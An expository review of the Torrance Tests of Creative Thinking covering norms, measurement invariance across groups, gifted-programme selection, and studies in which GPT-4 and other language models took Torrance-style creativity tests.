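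Scoring people against their own group goes further, because a person's group then affects their result. Krumm and colleagues argue for it because average scores in their sample differed by age and sex. The publisher of the Torrance Tests already accepts this reasoning for children's ages, so a six-year-old needs fewer ideas than a twelve-year-old to reach the 90th percentile, and few people would object to that. Schools can also buy local percentiles, which compare pupils only with others at the same school.

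The argument for own-group norms is stronger when a group's scores are low for reasons unrelated to creativity. If people who learned English recently think of as many ideas as others but take longer to write them down, comparing them with other recent learners gives a better picture of their creativity. Clinicians have a similar reason to use such norms. To judge whether a patient's memory has declined, a neuropsychologist needs to estimate how good it was before, and the scores of people of the same age and education are a reasonable guide.

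But a group can have a lower average even if the test measures it accurately. Its members may produce fewer ideas, perhaps because their schools gave them less practice, and separate norms would then hide a disadvantage that somebody ought to fix. If the test does underestimate the group, separate norms correct the average without improving the tasks. They would also be wrong for some members, such as recent learners of English who write quickly.

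Separate norms can also harm the people they are applied to. In 2021 the National Football League agreed to stop using race-based norms to decide which retired players qualified for compensation for brain injuries. The norms were based on the assumption that Black players started from a lower level of ability, so a Black player had to score lower than a white player for doctors to count him as impaired.

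The Argentine tables show most clearly the objection to using separate norms for men and women in selection. Among people aged 21 to 24, the 90th percentile for originality is 58 points for men and 72.5 for women. A course that took the top tenth of each sex would accept a man with 58 rare ideas and reject a woman with 72. The tables come from 79 men and 54 women who were not chosen at random, so part of the gap may come from who happened to take part.

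Age bands are the easiest adult norms to defend. Everyone moves through them, so no one is permanently held to a higher standard, and they would show how a 70-year-old compares with people of the same age, which the present table cannot. For sex and ethnicity, describing the sample and reporting the group averages would give researchers most of what they need, and two people who wrote the same answers would still get the same score.

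## Whether the tests measure the same thing in different groups of people

Two people who write the same answers get the same score, but those answers may not be equally good evidence of creativity for both. A child who is still learning English may title a drawing "Crocodile", which scores 0, because she doesn't know the words for a more imaginative title. A classmate who speaks English at home may get the same score for the same title because nothing else occurred to him.

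Comparing average scores can't show whether a test measures the same thing in two groups. If children learning English have a lower average, the test may be underrating them, or they may have had fewer good ideas for titles. Even if the averages are equal, the test may be underrating a group that would otherwise have scored higher. Researchers therefore check for measurement invariance, meaning that a test's items relate to the construct in the same way in each group.

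### A false gap between two groups

Factor models describe each score with a simple equation:

X = α + λξ + ε

X is a person's score on a measure such as titles, and ξ is the person's level of the trait behind it. The loading, λ, is how many points the score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept, α, is the baseline everyone in the group gets, whatever their trait level. The error, ε, covers everything else that affects the score, such as a lucky idea.

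Suppose the loading is 0.8 for everyone, but the intercept is 20 for fluent English speakers and 12 for children learning English, because they lack the vocabulary for clever titles.

| Group | Average trait | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent speakers | 100 | 20 + 0.8 × 100 | 100 |
| Learners, equally creative | 100 | 12 + 0.8 × 100 | 92 |
| Learners, more creative | 110 | 12 + 0.8 × 110 | 100 |

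The unequal intercepts create an 8-point gap between two equally creative groups. In the last row, the learners are more creative than the fluent speakers but have the same average score, so a school that compared only averages would call the test fair.

### Three levels of invariance

Researchers test for invariance in steps. They fit the same model to both groups, then constrain more and more of its parameters to be equal across the groups, checking at each step whether the fit gets significantly worse.

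Configural invariance means that the same scores belong to the same factors in both groups. If titles shared a factor with elaboration in one group and with fluency in the other, a factor score would combine different things in each group, and there would be no point in testing stricter levels of invariance.

The metric level also requires equal loadings, so that a 10-point difference in the trait produces the same score difference in both groups. If the loading were 0.8 in one group and 0.4 in the other, a 10-point difference in the trait would produce a score difference of 8 points in the first group and 4 in the second.

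The scalar level also requires equal intercepts, which rules out the false gap in the example. Two people with the same trait level then have the same expected score whatever their group, so researchers can compare the groups' averages.

A fourth level, strict invariance, also requires the measurement errors to be equally large in every group. Most researchers skip it because few tests meet it. It matters for selection because a school that uses a cut-off will misjudge more pupils in the group with the larger errors.

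The procedure can miss a bias that affects all the scores together. If children in one group have had little practice at drawing against the clock, all their scores on the drawing test may fall roughly in proportion to the loadings. In the model, this would look the same as a lower average on the trait, so the test would pass at every level. To detect such a bias, researchers need outside evidence, such as whether equal scores predict equal achievement in both groups.

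### The early case for fairness

Torrance reported in 1971 that race and social class made little difference to scores on his tests. In several early studies that Yoojoong Kim cites, Black pupils did as well as or better than white pupils on the drawing test. Torrance thought this was because creativity depends less on a child's schooling than other tested abilities do.

Results for sex were less consistent. Males scored higher in some samples and females in others, so neither sex has a clear overall advantage.

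The psychologist Kyung Hee Kim drew on this evidence in her 2006 review when she wrote that the drawing test "can be fair in terms of gender, race, and community status", as well as language background and culture. But the early studies compared groups' average scores, which cannot show that the test measures the same thing in each group. They also used the pre-1984 version, which had no scores for titles or closure. We would expect a child's language background to matter most for the titles score in today's test.

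### Ethnic groups in the 2025 study

According to Yoojoong Kim, nobody had tested whether the drawing test had the same structure in ethnic groups over-represented in American gifted programmes as in under-represented ones. Kim tested this using scores from the same 379 pupils as in the comparison of factor models.

The pupils all attended schools in one public network in the south-central United States. They took Form A in groups of fewer than 20, and a certified scorer at the publisher marked the booklets. There were 125 Hispanic, 112 Black, 68 Asian and 60 white pupils. These four groups were too small to compare separately, so Kim combined the Black and Hispanic pupils (237) and compared them with the white and Asian pupils (128).

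The model used was the one that had fitted all the pupils best, which has two factors and includes closure in both. The table shows its chi-square at each level, with a lower value meaning a better fit. The last column, calculated from Kim's figures, gives the probability of a rise in chi-square at least that large if the numbers newly set equal really were equal.

| Level | What Kim made equal | Chi-square | Probability of such a rise |
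|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which scores belong to which factor | 1.00 | – |
| Metric | The loadings as well | 8.93 | 9% |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | 14.13 | 16% |

Neither rise is significant at the usual 5 percent threshold, so the model held at all three levels. Kim concluded that schools could compare these groups' scores directly.

This is better evidence of fairness than equal averages, but it would not rule out a small bias. With groups of 237 and 128 and a standard deviation of 20, the difference between two average scores has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the study could easily have missed a bias of 3 points. A bias of that size matters near a cut-off. On a normal scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, 10.6 percent of people score above 125. If bias lowered every score in a group by 3 points, only 8.1 percent would.

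Combining Black and Hispanic pupils into one group may also have hidden differences between them. Acar and colleagues, who compared old and updated lists of common answers, suspected that originality scoring might put Black test-takers at a disadvantage. Such a bias would appear as a lower intercept for originality. Kim found no sign of one, but if the bias affected Black pupils and not Hispanic pupils, combining them would have roughly halved its apparent size.

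Kim's study has two other gaps that matter to schools. Kim left out the creative strengths, which count towards the Creativity Index, and did not compare the 131 pupils who were learning English with the rest. The drawing test has five to eight lines of instructions for each activity and requires written titles, so this comparison may be the most likely to reveal a problem.

### Boys and girls

Kim tested whether the same two-factor structure fit 178 boys and 201 girls (configural invariance). The software could not produce stable estimates for the two sexes together, even after Kim removed outliers and allowed more attempts. Kim concluded that the structure did not hold for both.

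That conclusion is stronger than the result supports, because a model that fails to produce estimates has not been shown to fit badly. This model estimates 14 parameters in each group from only 15 variances and covariances, so it could easily fail for technical reasons. A simpler model, with closure in only one factor, might have worked.

Kim also analysed each sex separately without deciding in advance which scores belonged together. In both sexes, fluency, originality and closure formed one factor, and elaboration and titles formed the other. This looks more like configural invariance than a failure of it. However, the two factors explained more than 100 percent of the differences in girls' fluency, which is impossible and suggests that the model was unstable for girls.

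There is better evidence of a difference between the sexes in the correlations.

| Pair of scores | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency and originality | .68 | .86 |
| Fluency and titles | .23 | .00 |
| Originality and titles | .40 | .07 |
| Closure and titles | .42 | .13 |
| Elaboration and titles | .51 | .48 |

Kim reports that only the first two differences are significant. But the same test, applied to the correlations in the table, shows that the differences for two other pairs, originality with titles and closure with titles, are also significant, and more clearly than the difference for fluency with titles. The sexes differ in four of the five pairs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

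Some of this is compatible with invariance, which does not require the two factors to be equally correlated in both groups. The factors correlated at .54 in boys and .31 in girls, which would make titles correlate more strongly with fluency and originality in boys. That difference can't explain the first row, though, because fluency and originality belong to the same factor.

Kim suggests that boys were less attentive to the long instructions and hurried to finish more drawings, which made their work somewhat less original, while girls followed the instructions more carefully. Kim calls the boys' pattern a trade-off between quantity and quality, but a correlation of .68 is strongly positive, so boys with more ideas usually had a larger number of rare ones too. Kim's explanation is a guess, because nobody interviewed the children or watched how they worked.

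The higher correlation also makes the difference between fluency and originality scores less reliable for girls than for boys. If each score has a reliability of .90, the reliability of the difference is .69 for boys and .29 for girls.

Earlier studies had found the same structure in both sexes. Krumm, Lemos and Arán Filippetti (2014), in *Factor Structure of the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking Figural Form B*, tested 577 Spanish-speaking pupils aged 9 to 14 and found that the two-factor model was invariant across sex. Girls still scored higher on average. If the intercepts were also equal, the test alone does not explain the girls' lead.

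*Construct validity and factorial invariance across sex of the Torrance Test* (Krumm, Arán Filippetti and colleagues, 2016) is the closest match to Kim's study. In it, 381 Argentine children aged 9 to 12 took the same form of the test, and again the structure held. The two samples are almost equal in size, so sample size alone doesn't explain the opposite results. The children differed in country and language, and Kim's model included extra relationships between scores that earlier researchers had not needed.

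In *The Innovative-Adaptive Model of the TTCT Figural* (2025), Kim and three co-authors advised schools not to compare girls' scores directly with boys'. One model that failed to run is weak evidence for that advice, especially when several earlier studies point the other way. The failure is a good reason to repeat the analysis with a simpler model and a few thousand pupils.

### Grades and ages

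Age may be a bigger problem than sex. In 2006 Kyung Hee Kim, Cramond and Bandalos found that the structure of the drawing test was similar for boys and girls but differed between grades. One possible reason is that the title a six-year-old gives a drawing depends partly on how well the child can write, whereas most eleven-year-olds can write whatever title they think of.

Grade norms avoid much of this problem, but it still arises when a researcher follows children from first grade to sixth and treats a rise in their raw scores as growth in creativity. Some of that rise may come from better handwriting or a larger vocabulary.

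The same difficulty affects comparisons between children and adults. Saretzki, Fratzl and colleagues (2026), in *Are children really more creative than adults?*, gave three tasks to 92 preschoolers (about five and a half years old on average) and 70 adults (mostly in their twenties). Everyone had three minutes to name uses for a tin can, which they could hold while they thought. They then drew whatever they liked, followed by an animal that does not exist. Five raters who did not know anyone's age judged the results.

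Adults' ideas and drawings were more creative than children's in all three tasks. The two groups tied only on novelty in the free drawing, where adults often chose subjects as common as the children's. The children spent less time on the two timed tasks, but allowing for this did not change the overall results. The children were more confident, though, and less anxious about finding uses for the can. When asked who was more creative, 79 percent of the adults said children.

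Saretzki and colleagues did not use the Torrance Tests or check for measurement invariance. Adults draw better and know more words than children, so part of their lead over children may reflect skills that the raters could not separate from creativity. The raters were also adults and may have guessed that some drawings were by children. To reduce the effect of fluency, the researchers scored only each person's three best uses for a can, so longer lists alone do not explain the adults' lead on that task.

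### Gifted programmes

Selection for gifted programmes can be unfair even when the test is fair. Black and Hispanic pupils made up 42.3 percent of enrolment in American schools but 25.7 percent of pupils in gifted programmes, according to federal figures that Lee (2021) cites in *Evaluating Program Diversity and the Probability of Gifted Identification*. English learners made up 10.4 percent of enrolment but 2.6 percent of pupils in gifted programmes.

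Torrance hoped that creativity tests would narrow these gaps, and some later evidence was encouraging. Yoojoong Kim cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Hodges and colleagues in which under-representation was worse where schools relied only on intelligence and achievement tests. In a Texas district Lee studied for the 2021 dissertation, differences between groups were smaller on the Torrance drawing test than on tests of ability and achievement.

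The most direct test of Torrance's hope gave less encouraging results. In *What Happens after Nomination?*, Lee, Rinn and Rambo-Hernandez (2024) analysed the records of 1,191 pupils nominated for gifted services in a Texas school district. Pupils from under-represented groups were as likely to get a place as other pupils with the same ability and achievement scores. A high score on the drawing test improved a pupil's chances, but these groups remained under-represented even with the test included.

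These findings are compatible because the groups had different average scores. A committee can treat pupils with equal scores equally and still admit fewer from a group with a lower average. The drawing test also had less influence than the other tests, since Lee's dissertation found that ability and achievement predicted who got a place better than creativity did.

Giving the drawing test more weight would narrow the gap between groups, but by less than the difference in points suggests. Suppose two groups differ by 12 points on an ability test and by 4 on the drawing test, both with a standard deviation of 20. The gap in the average of the two tests is 8 points, a third smaller than on the ability test. But averaging also brings everyone's scores closer together. If the tests correlate at .25, the average has a standard deviation of 15.8, so the gap shrinks from 0.60 to 0.51 standard deviations.

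The rule for combining tests can matter even more. Adding a test can only reduce the number of pupils admitted if they must pass every test, and can only increase it if passing one is enough. If 10 percent of pupils pass each of two unrelated tests, requiring both admits 1 percent of pupils, while requiring either admits 19 percent. Torrance wanted schools to use creativity scores to include pupils "who might otherwise be missed", which fits a rule that requires only one pass. But if the number of places is fixed, the choice of rule may make little difference to diversity. Lee describes a 2018 study by Lakin in which three ways of combining ability scores produced similarly diverse programmes once the programmes were the same size.

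Lee and colleagues studied only nominated pupils in one district. A test given after nomination cannot help a child whom no teacher or parent nominated. A district could find out how many such children it misses by giving the drawing test to a whole grade.

### Which comparisons are justified

A single study of 365 children supports comparing the average drawing scores of Black and Hispanic pupils with those of white and Asian pupils in grades three to five, as long as people put little weight on a gap of a few points. This evidence does not cover comparisons between Black and Hispanic pupils, or between children learning English and native speakers.

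Most of the studies support comparing boys' and girls' averages, so the comparison is reasonable for now, but fluency and originality may be related differently in boys and girls. Raw scores from different grades are a poor basis for comparison.

Nearly all studies comparing groups have used children and the drawing test. *Validez de constructo del TTCT* (2014) reports that a two-factor model fitted the scores of 465 university students well, but results from one group cannot show that the test works the same way in another. *Torrance test of creative thinking-verbal, Arabic version* is an exception because it examines whether the verbal test measures the same thing across gender, year of study and academic major.

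There is little evidence to support comparing Torrance scores between countries either. In *Cross-cultural measurement invariance of divergent thinking measures*, Guo, Lin and colleagues noted that no earlier study had checked whether creativity tests measure the same construct in different cultures. They compared 302 American and 316 Chinese college students, but on two tests other than the Torrance tests.

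If 25-year-olds outscore 65-year-olds on the drawing test, they may be more creative, or they may score higher at the same level of creativity, perhaps because they draw faster. The same doubt applies to a score gap between people and a language model.

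## GPT-4 takes the Torrance Tests

In the spring of 2023, three business-school researchers sent the publisher 32 sets of answers to the verbal test without mentioning that ChatGPT had written eight of them. ChatGPT was running GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. All eight sets scored at the 99th percentile for fluency and originality.

Guzik and colleagues had expected GPT-4 to produce many ideas, but its originality surprised them. A year earlier, Stevenson and colleagues had found that the older GPT-3 was less original than people on a similar task. Guzik's team concluded that AI now matched or exceeded human originality, and the University of Montana announced that AI had tested "into top 1%".

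### Why they chose this test

Many measures of creativity are questionnaires about a person's traits, habits or achievements, which are of little use with a chatbot. The researchers wanted a test that scores only what someone produces, and they counted a product as creative if it was novel and useful. The Torrance Tests suited them partly because STS had already scored thousands of people, which gave them a large group to compare with GPT-4. The verbal test also has six kinds of task, while the Alternate Uses Task has one.

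Another reason to use the Torrance Tests was that their items are unpublished. GPT-4's training text was therefore unlikely to include them, so the model would have to generate answers instead of repeating them.

The test items are not completely secret, though. *Measuring flexibility* (Grajzel, Acar and colleagues, 2023), an open-access paper published in January 2023, printed both of the test's "just suppose" scenarios. A model can also borrow an answer without having seen the item. Craft websites list many things to make from tin cans, and any of them earns a point if it is missing from the publisher's list of common answers. Answers to the "just suppose" scenarios are harder to borrow, because few people have written about what would follow from such odd events.

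### How a chatbot took a paper test

The researchers entered each activity's instructions word for word and gave no further guidance. They left ChatGPT on its default settings, which include some randomness in word choice, so the same instructions produced different answers each time. They began each of the eight attempts in a new session so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. According to the University of Montana Western's *Researchers Announce OpenAI's GPT-4 Matches or Outperforms Humans in Creative Thinking Tests* (2023), they used two variants of the test, presumably Forms A and B.

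They had to change two things. ChatGPT could not process images at the time, so for the asking and guessing activities they described the picture in simple, general words. And because it writes much faster than people do, they replaced the time limits with the maximum number of answers that the test allows:

- 25 for asking and for each of the two guessing activities
- 32 for product improvement
- 50 for unusual uses
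- 27 for "just suppose"

That makes 184 answers in all.

Research assistants then copied out ChatGPT's answers by hand. The researchers mixed them with the answers of 24 undergraduates, 11 men and 13 women aged 20 to 31, who had taken the test under the usual time limits. The students came from Guzik's entrepreneurship and finance classes, according to Shimek in the university's press release, *UM Research*. STS scored all the answers in the normal way.

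The handwriting hid the most obvious clue that GPT-4 had written the answers, although a scorer might still have noticed an unusually even style. Noticing it would probably have mattered little, because the scoring rules give scorers few chances to favour one writer over another.

### The scores

The table shows national percentile ranks for the whole test.

| Score | GPT-4: mean | GPT-4: range | Students: mean | Students: range |
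|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 99 | 99 | 61.2 | 3–99 |
| Flexibility | 97.1 | 93–99 | 56.8 | 1–97 |
| Originality | 99 | 99 | 59.3 | 5–99 |

All three differences are far too large to be due to chance. Three of GPT-4's attempts were in the top 1 percent for flexibility, two were in the top 2 percent and three were in the top 7 percent.

The students seem to have been typical of the norm group. Their averages are a little above the 50th percentile, but with 24 people each average has a margin of error of about 12 points. Their percentiles also varied about as much as those of 24 people picked at random from the norm group. So GPT-4's lead does not come from an unusually weak control group.

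### From the 99th percentile to "the top 1%"

Shimek's press release says AI matched "the top 1% of human thinkers" on a standard creativity test, and quotes Guzik as placing GPT-4 "in the top 1% of all human responses". Both phrases overstate the scores. The percentiles rank people's total scores, not individual responses.

The comparison group was the 2,718 people in the publisher's 2016 sample for "grades 13-plus". Shimek calls them college students, while Guzik (2023), in *An A.I. model faced off against 24 graduate students*, refers to college students and adults. (The 24 were actually undergraduates.) Either way, the sample doesn't represent adults in general. Its top 1 percent is about 27 people, and nothing suggests that they were exceptional inventors or writers.

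Percentile ranks also stop at 99, so GPT-4 would get the same rank whether it only just reached the top 1 percent or scored far above everyone in the norm group. This ceiling explains why all eight attempts have identical ranks for fluency and originality, even if their raw scores differed.

The time limits are a bigger problem. People get 45 minutes for the verbal test, or 40 according to *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*. A person would have to think of an idea and write it down every 13 to 15 seconds to fill all 184 spaces, so almost everyone runs out of time before running out of space. GPT-4 had only the limit on space. The researchers had a reasonable motive, since a time limit would mean little for software that can write a page in seconds, but GPT-4 and the people it was compared with did different tasks as a result.

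OpenAI limited how much people could use GPT-4 in one sitting, so the researchers sometimes had to wait and then type "Please continue the task." This prompt may also have encouraged GPT-4 to produce more ideas, and no examiner gave the students similar encouragement.

It is harder to tell whether the picture descriptions favored GPT-4 or the students. They affected three of the six activities, which account for 75 of the 184 possible answers. A short description leaves out details that a student could have asked about or used in a guess. But GPT-4 could read what was happening in the scene, while students had to work it out. GPT-4 may also have lost some points by asking questions that students could answer by looking at the picture.

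Finally, the significance tests treat the eight runs of GPT-4 as eight separate test-takers, but they all came from the same model and differed only through randomness in the choice of words. The runs are good evidence that a ninth would also have beaten the average student, but they are no evidence about other models. Eight runs are few even for describing a single model. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) ran each model 100 times on the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns as different in meaning as possible and scores the computed distance between them.

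GPT-4 may also have repeated ideas across its eight runs, and an unlisted idea would earn a point each time it appeared. Guzik and colleagues do not report how much the answers overlapped across runs. Overlap matters for brainstorming because many people who ask the model the same question may get much the same "rare" ideas.

### How much of the originality score is quantity?

Because of the fluency confound, anyone who fills the answer sheet with relevant ideas will get a high originality score unless most of those ideas are common. This gives language models a particular advantage. *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that they give as many answers as a test asks for, while people stop when they lose motivation. The study therefore scored exactly three answers per item from each person and model.

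GPT-4's originality score does not seem to be mainly a result of giving more responses. Guzik and colleagues write that the reviewers considered 95 percent of GPT-4's responses on the "just suppose" task original, compared with 24 percent of the students'. Giving more responses should not by itself raise the percentage that are original.

But these are almost certainly not percentages of responses. Grajzel and colleagues analysed the answers of 224 first-year students whose tests the same publisher had scored. On "just suppose", these students gave an average of 9.82 ideas and earned 8.34 points for originality, so about 85 percent of their ideas counted as original. If only 24 percent of the ideas from Guzik's students had counted, they would have averaged at most 6.5 points, even if they had all filled all 27 spaces. That is below the average for Grajzel's students, yet Guzik's students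 had slightly above-average originality scores on the test as a whole.

The figures make sense if read as percentages of the 27 points available, and the paper includes a chart of originality scores against these maximums. The table shows what the figures would mean on that reading.

| Group | Ideas | Originality points | Points as a share of ideas | Points as a share of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
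| Grajzel's students | 9.8 | 8.3 | 85% | 31% |
| Guzik's students | – | about 6.5 | – | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 26 to 27 | about 25.7 | 95–100% | 95% |

GPT-4 must have filled nearly the whole sheet, because it scored 25.7 points for originality and each idea can earn at most one. If 85 percent of the ideas from Guzik's students were also original, the students wrote seven or eight each. With a full sheet and the same share of original ideas, they would have scored about 23, so at least four-fifths of GPT-4's lead on this activity would come from the number of ideas.

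The correlations fit this explanation. Among Grajzel's students, fluency and originality correlated at .98 on both "just suppose" and unusual uses, so the number of ideas a student gave predicts their originality score almost exactly.

GPT-4 still has a small advantage when originality is measured as a share of ideas. At least 95 percent of its ideas were missing from the list of common answers, compared with about 85 percent of the students' ideas. GPT-4's longer lists could explain part of this gap, since obvious answers tend to come first.

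The Divergent Association Task asks everyone for ten words, so giving more answers cannot raise a score. According to the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*, language models, including GPT-4, beat the average person on this test but scored well below highly creative people. The test measures something narrower than the Torrance Tests, so the two results could differ for other reasons, but this is what we would expect if GPT-4 reached the top 1 percent on the Torrance Tests largely by giving long lists of answers.

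### Many ideas, fewer kinds

GPT-4's flexibility looks less impressive when each activity is considered separately. Guzik and colleagues compared the two groups with a t-test, which uses averages, and a Mann-Whitney test, which uses ranks. Neither test showed a significant difference in flexibility for guessing causes, guessing consequences or product improvement. For asking and unusual uses, only one of the two tests showed a significant difference. Both tests showed that GPT-4 was more flexible only on "just suppose". Its high overall score can still be real, because small leads on several activities add up.

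"Just suppose" is also an activity where the flexibility score adds little information beyond the number of ideas. Grajzel's students averaged 9.82 ideas and 8.61 flexibility points, and the two scores correlated at .99. A test-taker who fills the sheet will therefore get a high flexibility score almost automatically.

On the guessing and product improvement activities, GPT-4 gave significantly more ideas than the students but did not cover significantly more categories. This suggests that it often produced variations on the same idea, although a study this small could easily miss a real difference in flexibility. The researchers suggest that the instructions did not ask clearly enough for different categories, or that GPT-4's training had not prepared it for this. Anyone who gives 25 guesses about one picture may also start to run out of new categories.

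### What the study supports

The study supports the claim that in 2023, GPT-4 could respond to the verbal test's written instructions with enough relevant ideas outside the list of common responses to match the top 1 percent of 2,718 people. The people had a time limit and GPT-4 did not. The result was still an achievement for a computer program, because a model that produced nonsense or clichés could not have matched those scores.

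A typical idea from GPT-4 may not have been much more original than a typical idea from a student. The scorers also did not judge whether the ideas were good. Guzik and colleagues argue that the test covers usefulness because irrelevant answers score no points, but an answer can be relevant without being useful. They acknowledge that AI may not yet be able to tell which of its original ideas would work. In his essay, Guzik adds that they studied only GPT-4's output and not its creative process, which is probably very different from a person's.

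A fairer comparison would be easy to run. Researchers could ask students and a model for the same number of ideas, give the students as long as they liked, and have the publisher score the results. They could also pay the students for each relevant idea, to see how many they list when they have a reason to continue.

### A problem-solving contest

The same three researchers, Byrge, Guzik and Gilde, later tried a task that covers more of Torrance's definition of creativity, including choosing between ideas and developing one. Their 2025 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the creative process*, reports on three entries they made with GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, for an international school competition. The organiser, Future Problem Solving Program International, bases its work on Torrance's ideas. The other 68 entries came from teams of pupils in grades 7 to 9 in seven countries.

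The theme was how AI will affect the way people work, live, play and learn. Entrants followed six steps:

1. Identify challenges in the scenario.
2. Select an underlying problem.
3. Produce possible solutions.
4. Choose criteria for judging them.
5. Apply the criteria.
6. Develop the best solution into an action plan.

The researchers gave GPT-4o the same instructions as the pupils and submitted its output unchanged. Each entry consisted of an abstract of up to 150 words and a plan of up to 1,000 words. Trained evaluators scored the entries without knowing that any came from AI.

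| Criterion | Pupils' average | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness (out of 10) | 4.80 | 8.78 |
| Impact (out of 10) | 4.90 | 8.67 |
| Humaneness (out of 10) | 5.13 | 8.67 |
| Creative strength (out of 10) | 4.98 | 7.56 |
| Development of the action plan (out of 20) | 9.61 | 17.11 |
| Total (out of 60) | 29.42 | 50.78 |

One of the GPT-4o entries had the highest average score in the competition, and another came third. The differences between GPT-4o and the pupils were significant on every criterion except creative strength (p = .064). Byrge and colleagues say that GPT-4o only matched the pupils on this criterion, and suggest that this may be a weakness of current models.

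That reading is doubtful for a gap of more than two and a half points, because with only three AI entries even a large difference can easily fail to reach significance. An additional analysis in the same paper did find a significant difference (p = .011). GPT-4o's lead was smallest on creative strength, but three entries are too few to show that it is weaker there than elsewhere.

This study avoids two problems with the first. Nobody had a time limit, and each entrant submitted only one plan, so listing many ideas gave no advantage. But the competitors were mostly 12 to 15 years old, and GPT-4o would be better than them at writing a clear, well-organised plan of 1,000 words, whatever the quality of the idea. Adults have also written a great deal about the theme, which gave GPT-4o another advantage. College students or professional planners would be a better comparison.

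The evaluators also saw only the finished abstract and plan. Byrge and colleagues take the high scores for effectiveness and impact as evidence that GPT-4o can evaluate ideas, not just generate them. That may be true, but a model could also write a convincing plan around the first solution it produced. Researchers could test this by having evaluators rate all of GPT-4o's candidate solutions and checking whether it tends to pick the best ones.

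### Newer models

No model newer than GPT-4 appears to have taken the verbal test with the publisher's scorers, and no model at all appears to have taken the figural test that way. The best-known Torrance result for AI therefore still comes from a model from early 2023. Many current models can process images, so they could repeat the test without needing descriptions of the pictures. But a repeat could hardly show any progress on the main scores, fluency and originality, because GPT-4 already reached the highest percentile for both.

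Researchers have instead adapted the tasks and scored the answers in other ways. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) did this with newer models. *Pushing GPT's Creativity to Its Limits* gave GPT-4 an adapted picture completion task and used prompts both to generate and to evaluate the answers. These results cannot be placed on the publisher's percentile scale.

AI did less well in the closest available studies of drawing. In *Image-generation models exhibited higher perceptual similarity but lower originality compared to humans* (Liu, Kay and colleagues, 2025), models and people made pictures from incomplete shapes, much as in picture completion, and the models' pictures were less original. The University of Barcelona describes a different drawing study, in which evaluators rated visual artists as the most creative, followed by the general public, an image model guided by people and, far behind,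 the same model without guidance.

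## Torrance-style tests rewritten for language models

Researchers who want to rank a dozen language models can hardly use the published Torrance Tests. The items are protected, each form of the verbal test has only six activities, and a trained person has to score every answer by hand. With so few items, one lucky answer can decide which of two similar models ranks higher. Several groups have therefore written their own tests, usually keeping the four measures of fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration.

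### Seven hundred new questions

In *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 100 questions for each of seven tasks, and people checked that the questions were usable. Four of the tasks resemble activities in the verbal test: unusual uses, consequences, "just suppose" and improvement. In the other three, the model being tested lists problems that might arise in an everyday situation, copes with a strange one, or writes a story from a title such as "The Invisible Elephant". The seven tasks don't include the asking and guessing-causes activities, which Torrance considered central.

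Six models from 2023 answered each question in at most about 400 words. GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 under each heading. For four of the models, the table gives averages over the seven tasks, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Fluency | Flexibility | Originality | Elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.68 | 4.65 | 4.24 | 4.92 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | 4.51 | 4.46 | 4.04 | 4.89 |
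| Vicuna (13 billion parameters) | 4.24 | 4.04 | 3.47 | 4.44 |
| Qwen (7 billion parameters) | 4.01 | 3.92 | 3.37 | 4.39 |

Originality is the lowest score in every row, and elaboration is the highest. Zhao and colleagues concluded that language models fall short mainly in originality, which they found unsurprising in systems that learn from human writing.

That conclusion assumes that a 4 for originality is as hard to get as a 4 for elaboration. Suppose GPT-4 had also rated people's answers and given them an average of 3.5 for originality and 4.95 for elaboration. GPT-3.5 would then be well above people in originality and slightly below them in elaboration. No people answered the 700 questions, so there is no norm group for calculating percentiles, and nobody can tell which criterion is the models' real weakness.

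The scale also left little room for better models. GPT-3.5 already had a perfect 5 for fluency on unusual uses and on improvement.

The ratings are more useful for comparing one model under different conditions. Instructions that explained what a creative answer looks like raised flexibility and originality. When several copies of GPT-3.5 discussed a question for more than one round, originality rose most.

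### A check that partly checks itself

Zhao and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's ratings matched human opinion by showing 20 English speakers 84 pairs of answers and asking which answer in each pair was more creative. They turned these choices into scores using GPT-4's ratings. If GPT-4 had given two answers 4.6 and 3.9 and people preferred the second, the second answer received 4.6 as its "human" score. If people saw no difference, both answers received the average. These human scores correlated with GPT-4's at .56.

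Much of that agreement comes from the method. If the raters had tossed a coin for each pair, about half the answers would have kept their own GPT-4 score and the rest would have received the other answer's score. Even if the two scores in a pair were unrelated, the correlation across all the answers would be about .50, and ties would push it higher. A result of .56 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 and the raters agreed. Reporting how often they preferred the same answer would have been clearer.

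### Fourteen questions about a story

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) applied Torrance's headings to finished short stories. They asked eight people who write, study or teach writing how they would assess each heading in a piece of fiction, then grouped the 126 suggestions into fourteen yes-or-no questions, which they named the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. A story's score is the number of yes answers an expert gives.

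The researchers took 12 stories from *The New Yorker*, including ones by Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 (an early model from Anthropic) each wrote 12 more from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. Ten other experts, including writing teachers and literary agents, judged the stories without knowing who had written them. Three experts read each story. The table shows how often they answered yes.

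| Heading | Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 5 | 11% | 38% | 44% | 92% |
| Flexibility | 3 | 12% | 19% | 29% | 84% |
| Originality | 3 | 2% | 24% | 10% | 77% |
| Elaboration | 3 | 9% | 23% | 27% | 81% |
| All fourteen | 14 | 8.7% | 27.9% | 30.0% | 84.7% |

The professionals' stories passed about three to ten times as often as the models' stories. GPT-4 was furthest behind on the test for a second level of meaning beneath the surface. Experts found one in 89 percent of their readings of the *New Yorker* stories and 11 percent of their readings of GPT-4's stories. One expert complained that characters in the AI stories over-explained their feelings.

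The experts often disagreed on single questions, with an average kappa of .41 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed more on how many questions a story passed, with a correlation of .69, so the total is more reliable than any one answer.

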